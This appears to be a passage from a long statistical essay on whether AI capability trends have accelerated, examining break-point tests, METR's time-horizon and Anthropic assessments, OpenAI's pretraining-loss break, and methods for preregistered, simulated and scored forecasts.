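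For any given τ, ordinary least squares finds a, b and c. To test whether c differs from zero, the analyst compares the squared error of the straight line, RSS₀, with that of the bent one:

F(τ) = (RSS₀ − RSS(τ)) / (RSS(τ) / (n − 3))

where n is the number of models. A large F means that bending the line at τ removed much more error than one extra parameter normally would. Suppose the analyst chose τ before seeing the data, as METR did with January 2026 in its study of discoveries. A long series with no break and independent errors then gives an F above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

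Most analysts instead try every date, keep the one that gives the smallest error, and then test c as if they had chosen that date in advance. Noise makes any trend appear to bend slightly at some dates, and the search picks the date where the bend looks strongest. In a long, evenly spaced series, searching the middle 70% of the dates raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%.

The sup-F test, also called the Quandt–Andrews test, corrects for searching over break dates. Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F over all candidate dates, and Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when no break exists. In the example just given, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to about 6.4. It rises further if the search includes dates near the ends, where a single outlying model can produce the whole bend, or if the fitted line is allowed to jump as well as bend.

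BIC gives only partial protection because it penalizes τ as an ordinary parameter, and a date found by searching fits more noise than an ordinary parameter does. With 15 models, BIC requires a 30% cut in squared error, which corresponds to an F statistic of 5.2. If the search covered the middle 70% of the dates, BIC would wrongly favor a change in slope for roughly one in six straight trends.

That figure assumes independent errors, but successive models from one company tend to fall on the same side of the trend line, which produces more false breaks. With so few models, simulation is safer than a threshold from a published table. The analyst simulates thousands of datasets with a straight trend, the real release dates and realistic errors, finds the best break in each, and counts how often its F statistic exceeds the one from the real data.

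### The 2024 break in METR's time horizons

An analysis posted on LessWrong fitted a straight line and a bent line to the logarithms of METR's horizons, using only record-setting models. The bent line had the better BIC. To check whether a few models were responsible, the author removed a random fifth of the points, refitted both lines and repeated this a few thousand times. The author concluded that the bend was real.

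Some readers doubted that BIC could settle whether the trend had bent. One suggested updating from explicit prior odds, such as four to one in favour of a straight line. A BIC gap of 6 in favour of the bend is evidence of about 20 to 1, which would turn those odds into five to one for the bend. A gap of 2 is evidence of less than 3 to 1, which would leave the straight line ahead. Korenblit's 64% weight for a bent line, which allowed for errors in the human times, is closer to the evidence from a gap of 2.

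Another reader, with years of experience in bent-line regression, predicted that the estimated break date would shift by several months as points dropped out. The author tested this and found a median break date of 2024.31, or late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023, while the 95th was only 18 days after the median.

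The middle of that distribution is narrow, but it isn't a confidence interval. Each resample keeps four-fifths of the original models, so the resamples resemble one another more than fresh data would. For a simple average, the spread from this procedure is only half the real sampling error. The long tail back to 2023 shows that dropping a few particular models can move the break by more than a year.

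A rough formula gives a more realistic idea of the precision. The break is where two fitted lines cross, so a small error in either line moves the crossing, and it moves further when the slopes are similar. With n₁ evenly spaced models before the break and n₂ after it, the standard error of the date is about:

(2σ / c) · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and there are eight models on each side of the change in slope. If the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half, the estimated date of the change has a standard error of three and a half months, and its 95% interval extends about seven months either way.

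That is too wide to settle the cause. The LessWrong author thought reasoning models were the best of three explanations but an imperfect fit, because OpenAI's first one, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, months after the estimated break, and several models without reasoning also seemed to lie on the faster line. However, September is within seven months of late April, and three months after the break the two lines are only 0.43 doublings apart, less than the assumed error for a single model.

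Readers suggested another possible cause, which fits an earlier date: companies may have begun reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models that reason at length. Some people already suspected this because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for a model without long reasoning. The author later drew separate lines for reasoning and other models, much as Epoch AI did, and thought they fit well enough to be evidence that reasoning was the cause. But both changes happened within about a year, so a chart of horizons against dates can hardly separate their effects.

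### Anthropic's scores since October 2025

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns a different change in slope, at one company and about a year and a half later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessors worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their public estimate is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

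The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models for the fit. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR tried alternative assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change in slope, to 2.9.

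METR judged that the pace was about twice the old one, though its team was not unanimous and it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, including intermediate measures of training and estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers therefore can't check that evidence or tell how much weaker the case would be if it rested on the published scores alone.

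The benchmark ratio is also sensitive to the slope before the break. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger. If the index had gained 18 points a year in the earlier period instead of 15, a later pace of 29 would be 1.6 times the old one rather than 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also worries that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Saturation would normally hide progress at the top of the scale, though the statistical model has to estimate what the benchmarks no longer measure.

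Anthropic had been more guarded in August 2026, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the plausible range starts at 1.3, but the company's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

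### One jump or a lasting change

A bent line can't distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single jump, because it has no term for a jump. Suppose scores rise 15 points a year both before and after the break, apart from a single 12-point jump six months after it. A bent line fitted to the first year after the break has a slope of about 29 points a year, nearly double the earlier slope. At the end of that year, the scores predicted by a jump and by a lasting speed-up differ by less than two points. Six months later they differ by almost nine, so most of the information for distinguishing the two comes from models released after the suspected jump.

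At Anthropic, the suspected jump is Mythos, a line of models above its Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), agrees that one could argue from public models alone that progress stepped up once at Mythos and otherwise kept its pace. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, and these kept climbing along the steeper line instead of returning to the old slope. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

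This is the right kind of evidence against a jump, but not against anything else. It is limited because there are only a few unreleased models, and at least some appear to be versions of one another. It also depends on consistent dating. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which is sensible as long as the released models are dated the same way. If the released models were dated by public launch instead, the newest points would sit too far to the left and the last stretch would look too steep.

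A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different subsets of models, using Claude Opus 5.5 to make the plots, and added a jump to the bent line. The results differ in size, though not in direction:

| Version of the chart | Slope after the change |
|---|---|
| METR's bent line, no jump | 1.9 times the earlier slope |
| Jump at Mythos, Sonnet models left out | 1.63 times |
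| Jump at Mythos, faster slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |
| Mythos models left out | 34.8 points a year |

The rate in the last row can't last, because the Mythos models were gaining only 27 to 29 points a year and a line rising by 34.8 points a year would soon overtake them. dprkay suspects that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, an analyst who excluded the largest models to avoid the jump would find an even bigger acceleration, which those models had caused.

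dprkay's own guess is that the doubled pace is real but recent, with about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. The post also concedes that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise that happens to match what people expected. Looking through half a dozen versions of a chart for the one that makes most sense is itself a search, and no threshold corrects for it. Still, a jump at Mythos seems to account for part of the steepening and not all of it.

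### One company or the whole field

A single company's trend can change slope at a different time from the industry's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by company and finds that the industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then, but they began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. That later change is visible in Epoch AI's public scores without any internal data.

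So the industry didn't double its pace twice. Two companies' doublings can add up to little more than one for the industry as a whole. In an invented example, company A's gains rise from 14 to 28 points a year after year 1, and company B's rise from 16 to 32 after year 2.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Gain in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 114 | 116 | 116 | 16 |
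| 2 | 142 | 132 | 142 | 26 |
| 3 | 170 | 164 | 170 | 28 |
| 4 | 198 | 196 | 198 | 28 |
| 5 | 226 | 228 | 228 | 30 |

Company B doubles its pace after year 2, but this barely affects the best score in the industry because company A is ahead. An assessor who visited only company B would report that the pace of progress had doubled, and a forecaster who applied that doubling to the industry's already faster trend would count the speedup twice.

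Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. One would expect a smaller ratio if other companies had sped up before October 2025. METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

nostalgebraist's main question is about the cause. Everyone attributes OpenAI's speed-up of 2024 to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, because AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Why should the same twofold change at Anthropic, a year later, have a different cause? Anthropic might simply have scaled up that kind of training later. On this reading its faster pace would be a one-time gain of the kind that defenders of the steady trend describe.

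METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in starting the speed-up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase in speed, perhaps 80% of it. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, this would mean it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

The two accounts therefore agree about most of 2025 but disagree about 2026. nostalgebraist can accept the compute finding, since a company can move computing power from one kind of training to another without increasing its total any faster. But a company can only shift so much, and the longer the doubled pace lasts, the harder it is to explain without some continuing source of improvement, most obviously AI assistance.

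Hiring is another possible explanation. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers dprkay counts as quoted in the assessment, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. METR calls its 80% a guess with substantial uncertainty, and I think the public evidence supports a roughly doubled pace much better than it supports that share.

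### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest bend in any published series is in OpenAI's log-perplexity for 13 models. The fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham puts the breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% per year before the breakpoint and about 17% per year after it. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

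Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's fuller range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio varies so much because its denominator, the earlier slope, is close to zero, so a small change in that slope changes the ratio greatly. The difference between the slopes, 0.134 a year, is less sensitive to such changes.

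That earlier slope doesn't describe any period well either. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which followed within months. At 0.022 a year, that fall of 0.08 would take more than three and a half years. The line before the break therefore averages one quick drop with a long stretch of little net change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. An analyst who started the series with GPT-4 would get an earlier slope near zero, and so a very large ratio of the later slope to the earlier one.

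The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, from 2026. So OpenAI could train a base model that good a year earlier, and then went back to releasing weaker ones. A chart of the best score so far would show a step down in early 2025 and then stay flat until 2026. Its steepest part would start later and from a lower level.

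Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact of measurement, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The tokenizer change is a weak explanation for the break, because it came with GPT-4o in 2024, almost two years before the break. It could still have hidden some earlier progress. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, every token is harder to predict, and the models that use it look worse than they are. Correcting for that would make the earlier slope steeper and the ratio smaller.

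The sample comes from OpenAI's own code. Even if it stayed out of the training data, newer models may have trained on more code in the same style, which would help them predict the sample without making them better at prediction in general. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out from a single series. But the fall from about 0.91 to about 0.76, the level at which overfeed.news says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, is large compared with any in the previous three years, so some real change of pace in 2026 seems very likely.

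### Delayed work or faster research

The break can be explained without a speed-up in research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then released the accumulated improvements in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, which coincides with the break.

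The timing also fits. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three or four months. That is enough time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last and using computing power that OpenAI had bought but not yet put into pretraining. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

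The arithmetic supports gw's argument. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to a model at 0.76 in 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. If a company's research progressed steadily at that rate but its models didn't benefit from it for two or three years, the trend would show a long flat stretch and then a steep fall, a real bend even though the research never accelerated.

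What happens next depends on which account is right. overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The time needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 varies sevenfold:

| Yearly fall from now on | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.156, the slope since February 2026 | Under 5 months |
| 0.06, the average since GPT-3.5 | 1 year |
| 0.022, the slope before February 2026 | Nearly 3 years |

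If a backlog caused the steep fall, the slow pace of 2023 to 2025 was abnormal too, so extrapolating from either side of the bend would be a mistake. The middle row would then give a better forecast than the last one.

The explanation accounts for a backlog, but it accounts less well for how quickly OpenAI cleared it. AI systems may have helped find the faults in pretraining or combine two years of separate improvements. If so, AI caused part of the speed-up, even if the ideas were old. gw attributes the work to ordinary human effort, but the loss series doesn't show who did it.

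Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI can't have affected another company's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept declining. The companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

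Those shapes partly support both sides. Anthropic had no long stall and its curve bends much less, as gw's account predicts, so most of the sevenfold figure probably comes from OpenAI's history. But Anthropic's curve does appear to bend a little, and the backlog can't explain that. Possible explanations include faster research with AI's help, larger training runs in 2026, or noise in a short series.

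### A break in loss but not in capability

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in February 2026. If base models began improving so much faster that month, one would expect broad measures of capability like these to speed up too.

Reinforcement learning explains part of the mismatch, because it raises capability scores and hardly changes loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It is harder to explain why the scores didn't rise even faster once loss began to fall.

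In a 5 December note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and how well the finished model uses a long output to work through a problem. Both abilities raise benchmark results, since the ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need. The balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI. METR says such notes are reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and the three offer this only as a possible explanation.

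Suppose a capability score rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, better use of long outputs supplies 13 of the points and better base models supply two. In 2026, better use of long outputs supplies four and better base models supply 11. Loss then shows a sharp break and the capability score shows none, although both measures are correct.

The weak point of this explanation is that progress in using long outputs has to slow down just when base models speed up, and by about the right amount. That coincidence is less unlikely than it seems, because both kinds of progress draw on the same staff and computing power. A company that returns its attention to pretraining may have less left for reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown that OpenAI's spending shifted in this way.

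The capability indices may also have sped up by too little to detect yet. An ECI score is typically uncertain by about two points either way, so two models released nine months apart determine the yearly gain only to within about four points. Scores this uncertain would clearly show a doubling from 15 points a year to 30, but not a rise from 15 to 18.

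## Analyses that would give a more reliable answer

Most analysts who have tested AI progress for acceleration had already seen the data. Even without meaning to, they could choose the measure, the models and the date that made a bend look clearest. A more reliable test fixes those choices before the new results exist. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether METR's time horizon starts doubling faster after 1 January 2027 could publish this plan before that date:

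| Decision | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | 50% time horizon on one frozen set of tasks | Mistaking a change of tasks or units for a change of pace |
| Models | Every main numbered release from five named companies | Counting lucky records and leaving out disappointing models |
| Model dates | First day of public access | Steepening the end of the line by mixing internal and public dates |
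| Breakpoint | 1 January 2027 | Picking the date at which noise bends the line most |
| Rival curves | A straight line, a jump, a bend, and a jump with a bend | Mistaking a one-off jump for a lasting change |
| Score | Error in forecasts six months ahead | Rewarding a curve for following noise |
| Smallest change that counts | A doubling time at least a quarter shorter | Announcing a change too small to matter |
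| End date | 31 December 2028 | Stopping as soon as the result looks striking |

Choosing the end date based on the results makes false alarms more likely. For example, an analyst who tests for a change at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first positive result raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

The rule for choosing models requires someone to measure them all, which doesn't happen now. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes models whose results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

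A test of discoveries also needs a rule for which events count, to prevent recency bias. The plan could specify the problems, the standard of proof and the archive for dates, and use survival analysis to include unsolved problems.

It is too late to write such a plan for the 2024 break. The sup-F test can correct for searching for a break date, but not for the choice of measure and models. A cleaner check is to test whether the faster pace correctly predicts the results of models that have not come out yet.

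### Simulating steady growth

A simulation can show how often the whole procedure would find acceleration in a world that has none. It has four steps:

1. Place every eligible model on one straight line at its real release date, and add realistic differences between models.
2. Simulate each model's successes and failures on the actual tasks.
3. Estimate the horizons, select the models and fit the curves exactly as in the real analysis.
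4. Record how much the trend appears to steepen after the breakpoint.

The analyst repeats this 10,000 times. If 300 of the simulated histories steepen at least as much as the real one, steady growth would produce such a result 3% of the time. Each simulated history goes through the same selection and fitting, so the 3% accounts for lucky records and any search for a breakpoint.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used this approach to test a forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies. They generated artificial cost histories as long as the real ones, forecast from them in the same way, and checked whether the real forecast errors fell within the simulated range.

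The simulation must include the correlation between an AI's repeated attempts at the same task. These attempts usually all succeed or all fail, so simulating them as independent coin flips would make the horizon estimates look too precise.

The analyst should also run the simulation with a known acceleration built in, to measure how often the test detects it. Suppose eight models come out each year, they scatter around the trend by half a doubling, and the old doubling time is known to be seven months. If the doubling time then halves, a line fitted to the new models alone has only about a 16% chance of detecting the change after six months and about an 80% chance after a year, at a 5% false-alarm rate. After two years, the test has an 80% chance of detecting even a fall from seven months to 5.2. Failing to detect a change after six months is therefore very weak evidence that the trend has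 stayed the same.

### Measurement error and repeated tests

Fitting a line to published horizons ignores the uncertainty in each one. To include that uncertainty in the slope estimate, the analyst can use a bootstrap like METR's, but should also draw new human task times in each repetition.

All the models attempt the same tasks, so an error in a task's human time affects every model's results. Each repetition should therefore draw one human time per task and use it for every model. Drawing a separate time for each model would treat a shared error as many independent ones, which would partly average out. Guessed times should also have wider error ranges than measured ones. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of its tasks.

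Refitting the trend with each model left out in turn shows whether the result depends on any one of them. With eight evenly spaced models in a year, overestimating the last model's horizon by one doubling adds 0.67 doublings a year to the slope, which would make a true doubling time of seven months look like five months. Errors of that size often fall within METR's intervals, so a single model can make a steady trend look convincingly like an accelerating one.

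Repeating the test for each company and each field would show whether a speed-up is limited to one company or one field. For example, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but 164 on a software engineering version, so a trend ending with Astra would look steeper in mathematics than in software engineering.

Good data for such comparisons are scarce. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, but many of the benchmarks had less robust data than METR's own tasks.

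Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The analysis plan should therefore specify one main test and treat the others as checks on it.

### Forecasting with a random walk

"Steady growth" can mean two different things in these simulations. An ordinary trend line assumes that deviations are temporary, so a model far above the line says nothing about where the next one will be. In a random walk with drift, deviations last:

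y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the measure, μ is the average gain per step (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. After an unusually large gain, the forecast starts from the new, higher level and adds the usual drift.

The analyst estimates μ as the average of the last m changes, then adds τ times that average to the latest value to forecast τ steps ahead. The variance of the forecast error is:

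σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The variance of the forecast error is the sum of two terms. The first, τσ², comes from the τ future shocks, whose variances add up. The second, τ²σ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². With m = 10 and τ = 8, the total is σ²(8 + 64/10), or 14.4σ².

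The standard formula for a trend line gives a much narrower band. If the 11 points behind those ten changes come from a random walk, a line fitted to them has small residuals because it follows much of the walk's random movement. The formula then gives an average variance of only about 2.3σ² for a point eight steps ahead.

| Forecast eight steps ahead | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
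| Trend line, by its own formula | 2.3σ² | 1.5σ |
| Random walk with drift | 14.4σ² | 3.8σ |
| Random walk with persistent shocks | 25σ² | 5.0σ |

If each step is half a year and σ is half a doubling of the time horizon, the trend line's 95% band four years ahead extends a factor of about 2.8 above and below its central forecast. The simple random walk's band extends a factor of 13, which is about 26 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

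The table's last row is based on Farmer and Lafond's findings from past data. They made 6,391 forecasts, each from only five yearly changes and up to 20 years ahead, for products ranging from transistors to beer. Squared errors grew with the forecast period roughly in line with the formula, but were about twice as large. The best explanation was that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Allowing for this made the predicted errors match the real ones well. The table's calculation treats σ as known, and estimating it from the same ten changes would raise the variance by a further 29%.

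Adding information about production may not narrow the band much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the random walk with a method that links costs to the total amount produced. That method was only slightly more accurate, and both usually erred in the same direction.

Under the random walk, acceleration also needs stronger evidence, because shocks with lasting effects can make one period faster than another even when the drift is constant. With the same σ, five years of data before a breakpoint and two years after it, a fall in the doubling time from seven months to three and a half would be 2.9 standard errors, or about 2.3 with persistent shocks. That is fairly strong evidence if the analyst chose the breakpoint in advance. A fall from seven months to five would be only 1.2 standard errors even without persistence, which chance could easily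 produce.

Several of the method's assumptions may fail for AI:

- **Lasting shocks.** Errors in measuring a horizon are temporary, but the random walk treats them as permanent. The drift estimate also depends only on the first and last points, and the last is often the least certain.
- **Regular steps.** AI models come out at irregular intervals, and a series of records can never fall.
- **Constant drift.** If AI speeds up AI research, the drift itself will rise. Farmer and Lafond's data include some changes of trend, but transistors and beer do not improve their own production methods.
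- **A familiar pace.** Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, while time horizons have grown about 3.3-fold a year over the long run. Extending Farmer and Lafond's relationship to that pace would make σ nearly twice the value assumed here, though costs and time horizons may not be comparable.

Farmer and Lafond also tested only technologies that had improved significantly over the whole period, which excluded 13 of their original 66. A forecaster can't know that a technology will stay in that group. Their forecast errors may therefore understate the risk that progress stalls.

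### Scoring Cotra's forecast for 2026

Researchers can score a forecast published in advance without agreeing on which curve fits the past. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

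The latest results lie between those two forecasts. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish working-week tasks, which take people about 40 hours. That is a looser claim than a 50% time horizon, and METR changed its tasks during the year. Stronger models may also have raised the figure since. Astra was available by September, and if the figure doubled every 3.6 months, 40 hours then would become about 80 by the end of December. The table compares four forecasts with both figures and gives the errors in doublings.

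| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | If the result is 40 hours | If the result is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | About 19 | 1.1 too low | 2.1 too low |
| Cotra's January median | 24 | 0.7 too low | 1.7 too low |
| Doubling every four months | About 49 | 0.3 too high | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra's March guess | Over 100 | At least 1.3 too high | At least 0.3 too high |

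The seven-month trend does worse than the four-month trend in both cases. METR had already raised the possibility of a four-month doubling time in 2025, so this is evidence from new models that the faster pace continued through 2026. But the evidence covers only one year, and the change of tasks weakens it.

It is less clear whether Cotra was right to revise the forecast. A guess of exactly 100 hours is closer than the January median only if the result is above 49 hours, and METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two could easily put a result on either side of that.

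A full score should also judge the range, because a forecaster who gives only a median can't show how confident they were. A common method is the quantile score. If the result is above a forecast percentile, the penalty is the distance between them multiplied by that percentile's probability. If it is below, the multiplier is one minus the probability. Measuring distance in doublings, a result of 40 hours gives Cotra's January forecast:

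0.2 × 1.42 + 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.65

Lower scores are better. A forecast with the same median but a range of only 22 to 26 hours would score 1.04, so the rule penalises false confidence. If the result is 80 hours, Cotra's score rises to 2.15.

The January range was reasonably wide. On a logarithmic axis, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, almost the same as that of a random walk over the same period with σ set to half a doubling per half-year. The forecast's weakness was that its centre stayed close to the long-run trend. If the upper part of the forecast follows a normal curve on that axis, Cotra gave only about a 1% chance in January to 100 hours, which became the guess in March.

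One forecast can't show whether a forecaster's ranges are generally the right width. If Cotra published 20th-to-80th percentile ranges for 20 separate questions and the widths were right, about 12 of the results should fall inside them. Quarterly forecasts for several measures would produce 20 ranges within two years, though results for related measures would not be fully independent.

### Practical limits and the most useful new data

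Too few models have been tested, partly because testing capacity is limited. METR runs each model six times on each task, checks for cheating and often has to restart runs, so testing one model takes at least one to two weeks. Testing more models would help, but a company's successive releases often share a base model, so each adds less information than an independent model would.

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged that the set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fitting the curve differently can't solve this, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task provides little evidence about where it would start to fail.

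Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half for one full-time person. METR's timings count only successful attempts, so failed attempts would add to that total.

Time horizon may also become a poor measure of ability on very long tasks. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a months-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that reliably handles two-week tasks might make progress on much larger projects. Its time horizon could then grow enormously without a matching gain in ability. Cotra expects this approach to have limits, because splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

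Companies hold some of the best evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Anthropic told METR it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete on transparency. Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the dispute, though, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

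The most useful new data would come from a fixed, private set of tasks, ranging from minutes to several hundred hours, that METR ran on every major release and on older models. The longest tasks would be hard enough that the newest models could still fail them. Keeping the set fixed would prevent changes in the tasks from altering the slope, and running it on all these models would fill the gaps left by untested ones. The set needs short tasks because older models would fail all the long ones, leaving no earlier trend for comparison.

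The most valuable data companies could add would be dated scores for all their large models, including the disappointing ones, and the split of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would help distinguish faster research from a backlog of delayed work or a one-time increase in reinforcement learning. Companies could reduce the commercial cost by publishing the figures six months late and without describing their methods.

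METR could make the easiest improvement without new experiments by releasing anonymized records of who attempted each task, including failed attempts. ErnestScribbler and others could then test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks.
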